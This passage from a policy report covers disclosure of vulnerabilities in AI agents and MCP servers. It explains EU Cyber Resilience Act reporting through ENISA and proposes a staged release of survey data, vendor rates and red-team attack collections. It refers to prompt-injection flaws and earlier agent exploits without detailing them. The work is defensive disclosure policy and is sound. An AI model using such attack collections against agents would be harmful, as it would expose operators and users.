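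The manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the emergency response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is available, but may delay doing so for security reasons in exceptional cases. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by 14 September.

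Whether the Act covers an agent depends mainly on where the agent runs. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that they only access remotely. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance, which does not settle how the Act fits with the EU's separate AI Act. For agents, the guidance seems to have the following results.

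| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent that a company sells for installation | Yes | Users run it themselves |
| The same company's online service, if the installed agent cannot work without it | Yes, as part of the product | The manufacturer developed the remote processing that the product needs |
| Another company's model, which the installed agent uses over the internet | Unclear | It may not have been developed under the manufacturer's responsibility |
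| An assistant available only through a website | Usually not | Users do not install it |
| A free, open-source MCP server by an individual who earns nothing from it | No | Nobody has placed it on the market |
| The same MCP server inside a paid product | Through the paid product | The product's manufacturer must check the components it uses |

Organisations that support open-source software without selling it may count as "stewards", with lighter duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) includes stewards among those who must report, to the extent that they help develop a product, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes them as using the platform "once applicable", which implies their duty has not yet begun.

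These rules will not produce much prevalence data on their own. The legal definition quoted by ComplexDiscovery counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" of malicious use. A survey that finds 240 open servers therefore creates no duty to report. The six agent exploits described earlier, from EchoLeak to Friendly Fire, would not create one either, since no known attack followed them. The reports also go to authorities, not the public.

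The law can still help a finder who has evidence of a real attack. Sending that evidence to a manufacturer that has ignored earlier reports may start the 24-hour deadline, because the manufacturer can no longer plausibly claim it was unaware. ENISA will also receive information that outside researchers lack about which products attackers exploit. If ENISA published yearly totals by product type, researchers could compare them with the vulnerability rates they measure.

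### Releasing the data in stages

A research team with a new survey can combine several of these practices, giving each kind of data first to the people who can use it to fix vulnerabilities.

| What the team releases | Who receives it | When | Evidence for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rates | Everyone | At once | Judgement, because no trial has measured their effect |
| Instance list | Each operator receives its own entries, and hosting platforms receive those of their customers | At once, in private | Randomised trials, with gains of 2 to 47 percentage points from notices to owners and operators |
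| Named rates | Each vendor first, then everyone | In public after about 60 days and a second scan | Partial, from experiments with spam rankings |
| Attack collection | Affected vendors first, then vetted researchers | After vendors have had time to act | Judgement, although competition organisers already do something similar |

In the invented survey, the team would immediately publish the finding that 30 percent of 1,000 MCP servers are open, but never the servers' addresses. On the same day, it would write to the operators of the 300 open servers, the vendors of products A, B and C, the maker of the kit, and a coordinator. Sixty days later, it would scan all 1,000 servers again and publish the percentage of each product's servers that were open.

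The first step needs care because an aggregate rate can identify a product indirectly. If a survey covers only servers that run product A, its aggregate rate is effectively a named rate, so researchers should delay publishing it. The same applies to a survey of a small group, such as the hospitals in one city.

The team should also be ready to depart from the schedule. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, operators need a public warning quickly, and Anthropic allows only seven days. If the flaw is prompt injection, the team can still publish named rates after 60 days, even without a complete fix, but it should keep the list of vulnerable organisations private indefinitely.

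Sixty days is a compromise. It can seem too long, because customers will buy product A in that time without seeing its rate, and attackers may find the weakness on their own. It can also seem too short, because vendors fixed fewer than half of the 46 Project Zero reports within 60 days, and most of those needed a repair from only one company. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. This is a fair warning for flaws that volunteers must fix, but the process loses much of its value if attackers find the flaw in the first week. Thirty days may be enough for a missing password, because operators can protect themselves on the day they hear of it.

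Vetting also tends to favour large organisations. The organisers of Gray Swan's 2026 competition, for example, did not share the attacks with small companies that build agents. A start-up may be unable to prove that it deserves access, and a large vendor with access could study attacks on its smaller rivals. Giving more organisations access, however, increases the risk of a leak.

An independent organisation could reduce this conflict by holding the attacks and testing any company's agent on request, much as Gray Swan already does with models. A small developer would not receive the whole collection of attacks, but would learn which of its tools an attacker could misuse. Someone would have to pay for the tests, and the testers would have to make sure that customers were not submitting other companies' agents to learn how to attack them.
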